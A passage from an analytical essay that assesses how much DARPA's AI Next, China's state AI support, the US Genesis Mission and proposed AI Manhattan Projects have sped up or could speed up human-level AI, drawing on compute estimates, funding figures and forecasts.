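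But Everett was wrong that DARPA could cause the acceleration. If he were right, the AI of 2023 would not have arrived until 2038 without the campaign. But the transformer already existed, and OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, three months before Walker's announcement. Most of the later advances came from companies enlarging such models.

Even the common-sense research had other backers. In February 2018, Paul Allen had pledged $125 million to his Allen Institute, partly for a project on common sense. DeepMind was already testing networks with the violation-of-expectation method, as Gunning noted. AI Next probably brought general capability forward by a few months at most.

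DARPA's best defense is that it funded these programs as a hedge. Matt Turek, who had helped lead Machine Common Sense, said in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024) that DARPA asks what will happen in five or ten years if it does nothing, and tries to spread its money over several possible outcomes. Turek doubted that bigger models alone would lead to human-level intelligence. He pointed out that the military needs systems that run on small computers without an internet connection, and that it may have too little data for AI companies' methods.

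This is a good reason to fund alternatives, and the money isn't wasted if they turn out not to be needed. But it doesn't justify crediting DARPA with progress that came from the approach it was hedging against. By 2024 the agency was itself relying on that approach, in a contest to find and fix software flaws using models from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The benchmarks are better evidence that the program had influence. DARPA helped pay for several of the question sets, and OpenAI, Google and Meta used some of them to compare new language models. This gave companies a common measure of everyday reasoning when most language tests covered narrower skills. But the SWAG benchmark existed before the program, and companies had plenty of other evidence that larger models worked better, so they would probably have built larger models on much the same schedule without DARPA's funding.

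## China's state support for AI

Fourteen months before DARPA announced AI Next, China's cabinet published a plan to make China the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan was much broader than AI Next, which covered one agency's research. It assigned work to ministries, cities, schools, police forces, the army and private companies.

### The 2017 plan

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) provides in English, set goals for three dates:

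| Year | Technology | "Core" AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, with some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Leading the world in theory, technology and applications | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

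The industry targets are the easiest to check. An official said that the core AI industry exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and already above the 2030 target. But the figure depends on which companies officials count as AI companies, and the industry can grow quickly by selling products such as doorbell cameras, which may not bring human-level AI any closer.

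The technology goals did not specify what kind of AI to build. The plan's research subjects included big data, swarms, brain-inspired computing and unmanned vehicles, and it also called for models "with natural language understanding at the core". But according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, Chinese leaders then thought of AI mostly as separate applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation, and did not foresee what generative models would do.

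### How the money moves

The plan's section on funding gives no budget. It asks the state to guide spending and the market to dominate it. In practice, public money reaches AI in several ways:

- Ministries pay for research. The science ministry coordinated the plan, which added one new "megaproject" on basic theory to the government's existing research programs.
- Local governments offer subsidies, buy AI products and set up laboratories. High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese technology, credits the Shanghai AI Lab and others like it with basic research, industry standards and training.
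- State investment funds buy shares in companies. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook data in JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026).

The state has recently prioritized early-stage companies, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. This is risky because roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or deregistered in the past two years, and much of the investment probably achieved little.

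No reliable public total exists for China's state spending on AI. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) judged that Chinese government funding likely exceeds American government funding, but that American private investment is far larger than Chinese private investment. China's national AI fund has 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) to invest over its lifetime. That is about 3 percent of American private investment in AI, which Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, puts at $285.9 billion.

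### Police cameras and shop software

The best evidence that Chinese state support sped up any kind of AI comes from facial recognition. A company that runs facial recognition for a police department gets access to street video it could not buy elsewhere. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) examined whether such companies then made more software for other customers, such as shops that want to track people from aisle to aisle. Police work could also have reduced this output, because it takes up engineers who could have been writing software for shops.

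The economists compared two groups of companies that had all won police contracts. Comparing them with companies that had no police contracts would have been misleading, because stronger companies win more contracts. They called a company's first police contract "data-rich" if the local area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. Both kinds of contract bring money, prestige and official contacts, but a data-rich one should bring much more video.

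The researchers matched 7,837 facial-recognition companies with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and counted the software products each company registered with the industry ministry. The table shows how many products companies had added three years after their first police contract, adjusted for industry-wide growth and lasting differences between companies.

| Type of software | After a data-scarce contract | After a data-rich contract | Difference |
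|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

The differences equal 20.2 percent of the companies' earlier commercial output and 51.9 percent of their earlier government output, so the extra police work did not crowd out commercial products.

Companies with data-rich contracts were older, had more capital and had made more software before the contract than the other group, but their output had not been growing detectably faster. The result also held when the economists counted only major releases, left out Beijing and Shanghai, or looked only at companies whose first contract was outside their home province. Controlling for local wealth and the contract's value made little difference.

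Beraja and colleagues measured access to data only indirectly, through the number of cameras. The commercial gain was 1.0 products after one year, 0.5 after eighteen months and 1.9 after three years, so its exact size is uncertain. They also counted products without measuring how well the products worked. They note that favoring some companies could discourage others from entering the market. The whole industry may therefore have gained less than the favored companies did.

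This evidence is still unusually good because it includes a plausible counterfactual, which allows a rough estimate of the acceleration. Companies with data-scarce contracts took three years to add 5.8 commercial products, while those with data-rich contracts took about two years and five months. The extra data therefore saved them roughly seven months.

The street video helped companies with a narrow perception task, matching faces, but the study does not test whether their software became better at anything else. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, gives reasons to doubt that such data helps general models much. Chinese and American companies first train their language models on much the same web pages, only about 1.1 percent of which are in Chinese. A growing share of computing then goes into further training on specialized tasks, for which street video is of little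 use.

There could still be indirect benefits. Companies with data-rich contracts also produced more software for storing and managing data, which suggests they learned skills with wider uses. Employees can also move into other areas of AI. For example, Yan Junjie worked at SenseTime, a leading facial-recognition company, before founding the language-model company MiniMax.

### The institutes that aimed at general AI

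Beijing has two state-backed institutes that pursue general AI directly. The science ministry and the city government helped set up the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in 2018. In June 2021 BAAI announced WuDao 2.0, a model for text and images with 1.75 trillion weights, ten times as many as GPT-3.

That comparison made WuDao look better than it was, because WuDao was a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many parts that uses only a few of them for each word. Adding weights to such a network takes little extra computation, but each weight contributes less than in an ordinary network. WuDao 2.0 never became a widely used product.

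BAAI's more lasting contribution was probably its people. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor who led WuDao, had also helped found the company now called Z.ai. In March 2021 he and colleagues at Tsinghua, BAAI and elsewhere published the first language model in the GLM series, which Z.ai still develops. One of his co-authors, Yang Zhilin, later founded Moonshot AI.

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) took a different approach. Zhu Songchun, who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, to start it in 2020, thinks general AI should learn from small amounts of data and have its own values and understanding of cause and effect. In January 2024 BIGAI presented Tong Tong, a simulated child that it said had the abilities of a three- or four-year-old. The project resembles DARPA's attempt to match an 18-month-old, and both can be justified as hedges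 in case language models stop improving. Language models have kept improving so far, and BIGAI has had much less influence on general AI than Chinese companies have.

### Who paid for the leading models?

The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) lists Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as the companies behind China's most important models. All four have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. None began as a facial-recognition company.

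DeepSeek is the strongest evidence against crediting the state for China's AI progress. Liang Wenfeng, who runs a hedge fund, was the company's only funder until April 2026, according to Exame's *Fundo estatal da China quer liderar rodada que deve avaliar DeepSeek* (2026). State investors therefore did not help fund R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025.

The state invested in DeepSeek later, taking a small stake. *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised $7.4 billion. Liang led the round and kept control. According to Caixin, the national AI fund invested about 980 million yuan, around 2 percent of the round and 0.3 percent of the company. In October a second group of investors put in nearly $16 billion, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that they included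 some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

Of Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot, Z.ai has depended most on public institutions. It grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua, a public university, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, still credits some of Z.ai's GLM models to both the company and Tsinghua. In 2025, Z.ai took money from funds backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Alibaba funds its models from its own business. Moonshot relied mainly on private investors, including Alibaba, before China's national AI fund joined a funding round that valued the company at $35 billion.

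Public universities are the one form of state support common to all four companies. Liang studied at Zhejiang University, and DeepSeek hired many recent graduates of Chinese universities. Yang studied at Tsinghua but earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, so some of the credit for Moonshot belongs to American institutions.

Public computing seems to have mattered little at first. DeepSeek trained its early models on Nvidia chips that it and Liang's hedge fund had acquired. China is building a national computing network, but High Capacity reports that some of its data centers are poorly built and that the country's total computing power is still far below America's. Public computing may be starting to matter more. War on the Rocks reports that DeepSeek came to prefer state-backed investors because they could offer access to computing as well as money.

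### How far behind is China?

Most estimates put China's best models several months behind America's, but some measures make the gap look much smaller.

| Estimate | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average across models | 2023–2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| CAISI, for DeepSeek V4 | Spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Summer 2026 | About 6 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, on one benchmark | October 2026 | 3 percent |

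CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, treats models like students taking an exam. It estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task, so that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

It then finds the American model with similar ability and checks when that model came out. DeepSeek V4 matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar to a model that OpenAI had released the previous December, so by the same reasoning GLM-5.2 was about six months behind.

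CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China's, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 seemed only two months behind.

A gap of 3 percent is hard to interpret because its size depends on how difficult the questions are. In CAISI's tests, V4 scored 90 percent on science questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On a private programming test, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI's overall ratings imply that on a task where V4 has an even chance of success, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

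Rankings also change quickly. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had overtaken some leading American models. Kimi K3 ranked third on one index that month but fell to ninth by mid-September. At the end of November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that the gap between Chinese and American models could widen to nine months because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

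### Did the state lead or follow?

People who think the state drove China's rise in AI can point to the universities, the police contracts and the 2017 plan, which signaled to local officials and investors that AI was safe to support. The Carnegie Endowment calls the plan a catalyzing force. Without that signal, founders like Yang might have found it harder to raise money or hire trained people.

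The other interpretation is that companies led and the state bought shares in the successful ones. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) takes a middle position. It attributes most of the industry's growth to private companies, but says that state support made the industry more competitive and that some of the spending was wasteful.

For language models, the evidence favors the second reading. The national AI fund has disclosed three direct investments, all in companies that already had leading models. The valuation under discussion for DeepSeek's first round rose from $20 billion to $45 billion in less than a month, so the company had plenty of offers. State money invested at that stage mostly replaces private money, unless it comes with computing power that private investors can't supply. The universities are the main exception, since they were training researchers decades before DeepSeek existed.

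Even if the state deserves most of the credit for China's progress, catching up with the United States does not necessarily bring human-level AI sooner. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model from 2023 to 2025 came from the United States. Some of China's progress also depended on American models. American security agencies said in September 2026 that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from them. China can still speed progress toward human-level AI by publishing methods that other laboratories adopt, as DeepSeek has done, or by pushing its rivals to move faster. American officials already cite Chinese competition to justify their own programs.

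China's public universities may have done more than its AI plan to change when human-level AI arrives, partly by training people who then left China. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, according to Qian, and many of them took their first degrees in China. Of 100 such researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

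## The Genesis Mission and proposals for an AI Manhattan Project

American officials often compare their AI plans to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and this makes it easy to confuse an existing federal program with a proposed one. The existing program is the Genesis Mission, which is run by the Department of Energy and applies AI to science. The proposal is for a crash program to build AGI. A commission that advises Congress has recommended one, and researchers have estimated how much sooner it could train a very large model.

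### What the Genesis Mission does

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the Energy Department to build a single platform for scientists. The platform combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, rented cloud computing, federal scientific datasets, robotic laboratories and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks).

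Suppose a chemist wants a molecule that pulls a rare-earth metal out of crushed rock. An AI agent could propose ten thousand candidates, and a supercomputer could simulate how each one binds to the metal. A robotic laboratory would then make and test the best twenty, and the agent would use the results to propose better candidates.

AIP reported at the launch that the official goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs the mission, says the country spends $1 trillion a year on research and development, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. There is no agreed measure of scientific productivity, so it will be hard to tell in 2035 whether it has doubled. Gil's own expectations seem to vary. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific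 Discovery* (2026) reports his prediction that research will run a hundred times faster, fifty times the official target.

In March 2026 Gil announced a first funding round of $293 million, Swissinfo's *EEUU anuncia 293 millones de dólares para acelerar la innovación científica* reported. The department received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects in the first year. The last of these came in October, in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), along with 12 larger "Phase II" awards that average about $13 million each. They include:

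- a detailed computer model of SPARC, a fusion device that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building
- a fivefold expansion of a database of RNA structures, for training models that could help engineer hardier crops
- software to run and design particle accelerators with less human help
- faster design of chips that can survive radiation, extreme cold and space.

Most of these projects don't depend on one another. If the crop researchers fail, the fusion researchers can carry on. The mission therefore avoids the main risk of Strategic Computing, whose parts had to work together.

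### The money

About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Companies have committed another $2.5 billion, mostly as computing time and access to their models.

Five billion dollars is a lot for a science program but not for AI. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $5 billion would last the company six to seven weeks. The comparison with the Manhattan Project also looks strained, because that project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today.

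By late November, Congress had not passed final funding for fiscal 2027 either. The White House had asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers rejected the request. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. In late November the department was operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires at midnight on December 11. Gil told FedScoop that funding was limiting the mission's impact.

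Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, notes reports that Gil's office is diverting research funds to Genesis, though Gil disputes them. If the reports are right, some of the mission's spending replaces spending on other science instead of adding to it. This would matter a great deal to physicists who lose their grants, but it probably wouldn't change when human-level AI arrives.

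### Does it build general AI?

The executive order never mentions general AI. It promises a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", but it calls for "domain-specific" models. A model trained on RNA structures, for example, may predict how a new strand will fold, but it can't draft a grant application. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Gil says people overlook that "it's AI for something — for science, for engineering." The mission relies on companies for general abilities, and its partners include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

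The October announcement could confuse readers because the department now calls the technology "Super Intelligence". The term here covers software for mapping underground heat and designing enzymes. It does not mean the government has built, or is trying to build, a machine more intelligent than people.

The mission could still speed up AI indirectly. Staff at the national laboratories have cleaned up hundreds of datasets so that AI systems can learn from them, and companies with access could use these datasets to make their general models better at science. The laboratories also have many hard problems whose answers can be checked by simulation or experiment, and developers need such problems for reinforcement learning. New fellowships will train people, and cheap fusion power would be very useful to data centers if it arrived in time.

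None of this seems to have happened yet. In his November interview with FedScoop, Gil described the first year's work on the platform, projects, partners and datasets, but mentioned no improvement in AI models themselves. Of the projects above, the one on chip design comes closest to that, but its chips are for places like spacecraft, not for training language models.

So far, the Genesis Mission mostly uses companies' AI without adding to it, and it probably has almost no effect on when human-level AI arrives. But one year is a short trial, and useful by-products can take much longer. When the Energy Department helped fund Stanford's Brook project, it could hardly have known that Nvidia would later draw on it.

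### Europe's computing centers

European plans are closer to general AI in one respect, because they include centers meant for training very large models. In February 2025 the European Commission announced plans for "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips and funded by both public and private money. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven gigafactories, at a cost of about €30 billion.

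This is roughly $35 billion, or a little less than Anthropic spends on computing in a year at its current rate. Anthropic also decides how to use all its chips, whereas seven centers in different places would divide theirs among many users. The centers could help a European company a lot if it can't otherwise train a large model in Europe. But they are more likely to affect where such models are built than how soon the best ones are built.

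### Proposals for a government AGI project

The most prominent American proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it on relations with China. In November 2024 the commission recommended, first among its proposals, that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It suggested giving AI, cloud and data center companies long-term contracts and giving their orders priority under defense procurement rules. It didn't specify a budget or say who would be in charge.

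In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays that forecast a government AGI project rather than proposing one. He predicted that some form of the project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI to become so important to national security that officials would not leave it to startups, which he thought could not protect their secrets from foreign spies. In his scenario, the leading companies would keep working on AI, but as something like defense contractors.

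No such project had begun by early December 2026, but Aschenbrenner's deadline had not yet passed. His argument was mainly about security and control, so it could be right even if a government project did not make AI arrive sooner. Similarly, the commission mainly aimed to beat China.

### Epoch AI's estimate of the speedup

Berg and Ho (2025) made the most careful estimate of how a government project could affect the timeline for AI, in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for Epoch AI. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool private companies' chips, and spend as large a share of GDP for three years as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program did at its peak. Apollo's peak share was about 0.8 percent, or $244 billion a year today.

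They then calculated how much training compute this would buy, starting from the price and speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside 20 percent for other costs | $244 billion × 0.8 | $195 billion a year for hardware |
| Buy for three years, with chips improving by 30 percent a year for the same money | $195 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) | As much as $779 billion would buy in the first year |
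| Convert dollars into speed | × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Use shorter, 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed | × 2 | 3.4 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Allow for the 60 percent of capacity that goes unused | × 0.4 | 1.4 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Train for 100 days | × 8.64 million seconds | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

Chips never reach full speed in training, partly because they wait for data from one another, so 40 percent utilization is a reasonable assumption. The total is nearly 6,000 times GPT-4's estimated training compute.

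In a second estimate, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales and assumed that the project would take over most of the AI chips in the United States. They arrived at the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. An earlier Epoch AI report had considered whether training compute could reach that size by the end of the decade if it kept growing fourfold a year. A national project could reach it by the end of 2027, so Berg and Ho put the acceleration at about two years.

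The lower estimate gives a smaller gain. The largest training run at the time of the estimate was for xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs keep growing fourfold each year, they will pass 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2029, only about fifteen months after the project's run would finish.

Much of the gain doesn't depend on new money. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling existing chips under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much computing. If computing grows fourfold a year, that increase equals about one year of growth.

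Electricity looked like less of an obstacle than the project's size would suggest. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and power plants of even half that size have typically taken about five years to build. But American companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project's orders priority. Prioritizing orders this way may be the clearest example of something a government could do that companies couldn't do alone.

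### Private spending catches up

Private investment has grown so much since this calculation was made in July 2025 that the government would have to spend far more than it did on Apollo just to match it. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, May 2026) reported that worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. That is about four times the imagined project's budget and equal to around 3 percent of American GDP, though not all of the spending is American.

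OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that total had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, it would reach the equivalent of 27 million by the end of 2027, the same number as Berg and Ho's national project would have by then. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was at least 10 gigawatts of data center capacity, more than the 7.4 gigawatts the national project would need.

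OpenAI might miss that forecast, and the industry is growing more slowly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that new AI computing capacity was growing about 2.5 times a year. OpenAI also needs many of its chips to serve customers, so it could not use them all for one training run. Still, what looked like a national emergency effort in 2025 is now similar to one large company's plans for next year.

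If the government spent $244 billion a year on top of the private $1 trillion, it would buy at most about a quarter more computing, equal to roughly two months of growth when computing grows fourfold a year. This assumes that chip prices would stay the same. Epoch AI reported that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30 percent in 2026, probably because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much. Government purchases would push prices up further, at least until manufacturers could build more factories. Some of the money would also buy chips that companies would otherwise have bought, so the crowding-out objection applies to hardware as well as to researchers.

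Pooling computing still offers a larger gain, because the leading companies remain separate. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most computing probably used less than half together. Merging the five would give one organization perhaps three to five times what OpenAI had.

But the merged organization would inherit the companies' customers as well as their chips. If it moved most of its computing power from running chatbots to training models, it would lose much of the revenue that pays for new chips, and the government would have to make up the difference.

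### Why more chips may not mean better AI

Even with enough chips, a laboratory can't jump straight to a model a thousand times larger, because it has to test whether its methods still work at each size along the way. If each tenfold increase takes four months of trial runs, a thousandfold increase takes a year. Extra chips don't shorten this much, since each test depends on the last. Berg and Ho raise this objection themselves and suggest it may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model for its time, took longer and needed far more human effort than expected.

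A more basic problem is that computing power is only one source of progress. Developers also find better algorithms and data, which reduce the training compute needed to reach a given ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the transformer and the first reasoning models as examples.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of the compute for the run in Berg and Ho's calculation, and less than Grok 3 used the year before.

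The word "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a discussion of the figures on the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Kaplan was also writing about only one company. But he knows what Anthropic used, while outsiders have had to estimate it, and he says their estimates have typically been too high.

Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models gives a second reason for doubt. "Pretraining loss" measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and more computing at that stage usually lowers it. The capability scores are from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. The numbers come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

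| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was clearly the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 scored higher on capability because OpenAI had given them much more reinforcement learning afterward. A government project that spent three years preparing for one enormous pretraining run in 2023 could have missed the gains from reinforcement learning completely. But reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing power, so the table is stronger evidence against relying on a single giant run than against buying chips.

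Anthropic could apparently have done much larger runs. Epoch AI thinks the company probably had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, a million H100s can do 10²⁶ FLOP in a day or two. Real training is less efficient, and Anthropic's chips are spread over several sites. But even if training took ten times as long, the company would have needed all its chips for only a couple of weeks. It must have been using most of its computing power for other things, such as experiments and serving customers.

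Experiments are the best argument for a project that survives these figures. Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work, and Kaplan himself calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45.

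If pooling quadrupled researchers' computing for experiments and changed nothing else, software progress would be about 1.9 times as fast (4^0.45). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the recent speedup in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that accounting for growth in computing for experiments brings AI's share below half. The model's exponents are assumed rather than measured, but it explains how algorithms can account for most progress while companies still compete fiercely for chips.

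Better algorithms also reduce the time saved by pooling computing, because they speed up progress even without it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a standard finding that the computing needed for a given ability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued alongside fourfold annual growth in computing, a one-time fourfold boost would equal about seven months of overall progress, rather than a year. MIRI's estimate for recent models is between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, which would reduce the boost to three or four months of progress. Neither calculation includes the faster experiments that pooling would allow.

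### Secrecy and conflict

A project modeled on the Manhattan Project might save a lot of duplicated work, because the companies would share their best methods. But it would presumably also be secret, which could slow it down. Some of the many leading researchers who came to the United States from China could not get security clearances, and others might refuse to work for the military. The original project could recruit refugees from Europe because they had strong reasons to want Germany to lose.

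China might also respond to such a project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in March 2025 that an American bid for a monopoly on superintelligence would invite sabotage, such as cyberattacks on data centers. Berg and Ho have a related worry about their own estimate. A government might start such a project only during a crisis over Taiwan, where Nvidia's most advanced chips are made, and a war there could cut off the chips just when the project needed them.

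The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also weaker than it sounds because several companies are already trying to build AGI, with more money than the proposals would provide. No company was going to build an atomic bomb in 1942, so almost none of the Manhattan Project's work would have happened without the government. My best guess is that a national project started now would bring human-level AI forward by between zero and one year, almost entirely by pooling resources, and that a badly run one could delay it.

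### How likely is a government-led project?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, held a workshop to forecast whether the US government would end up in charge of developing advanced AI. For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy about "AIR-10", meaning AI that makes AI research ten times as fast. The participants were first shown who had led the development of earlier technologies, such as the computer and the atomic bomb, and then made estimates, discussed them and revised them.

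On average, the forecasters and policy experts gave a 34 percent chance that a US government-led project would build and acquire the first AIR-10, assuming it first appears in the United States by 2035. The overall chance of a successful government project must be lower, because that assumption may not hold. The forecasters averaged 28 percent and the policy experts 40 percent. Their 90 percent confidence intervals ran from 11 to 61 percent on average.

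| Type of project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Government-led consortium | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalized company | 4% |
| Company under legal compulsion | 3% |

Only the government laboratory resembles Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs. In most of the other cases, private companies would still do much of the work, as Aschenbrenner expected. The participants thought a civilian department such as Energy was slightly more likely than the military or intelligence agencies to control any government-led project, by 54 to 46 percent.

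The workshop asked who would build such a system, not how soon. The 34 percent figure would include a case in which a government took over a company's project a few months before it succeeded, even if the takeover did not change the date.

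## How to tell better perception from greater general capability

Several of the programs described so far produced software that got better at recognizing words, faces or actions, and their backers often presented this as progress toward thinking machines. To judge such claims, we have to ask two separate questions: whether the system is general, and whether its method leads toward general systems.

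A system's breadth does not always show whether its method can lead to more general AI. The n-gram models in 1990s dictation software could not hold a conversation, but they learned to predict the next word, as large language models do. Conversely, a company could build a fairly broad system by connecting five hundred programs, each written by hand for one office chore, but that method would not lead to more general AI.

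### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus warned against reading too much into a narrow success. He described a "first-step fallacy", the assumption that AI research has been moving along a single line that ends at human-level AI, so that any improvement, however trivial, brings it closer. He took the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher, and returned to it in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward a moon landing.

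AI researchers did not take Dreyfus's criticism well. In his reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968), Seymour Papert made fun of an argument that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was right about that, since a robot was playing ping-pong by the 1980s. But Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), judged Dreyfus's criticism very prescient overall and thought it could have improved the field if he had been less antagonistic.

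The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell restated the warning in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She wrote that when people see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area, they often assume the whole field is that much closer to general AI. Her examples of systems that people had described as first steps were the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-show program Watson, and GPT-3. Like Dreyfus, she thought such claims overlooked the obstacle of common sense.

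Of Mitchell's three examples, Deep Blue and Watson contributed little to today's general models, but GPT-3 was an early version of them. People made similar claims about all three at the time. The fallacy is therefore a good reason not to treat a narrow success by itself as evidence of general progress, but it doesn't help identify which successes do contribute to it.

The monkey comparison has the same limitation. A medieval firework didn't get much closer to the moon than a monkey in a tall tree. Measuring only their heights would not have shown that rockets could keep going higher as people built bigger ones with better fuel, while trees stop growing.

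### Why perception might count

The simplest reply to Dreyfus and Mitchell is that perception is part of general intelligence. In the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, seeing and hearing are worth 20 of 100 points. An office assistant that can't read a chart or follow a phone call will fail at many jobs, however well it reasons. On this view, better perception raises general capability, but only by as much as perception counts toward the total.

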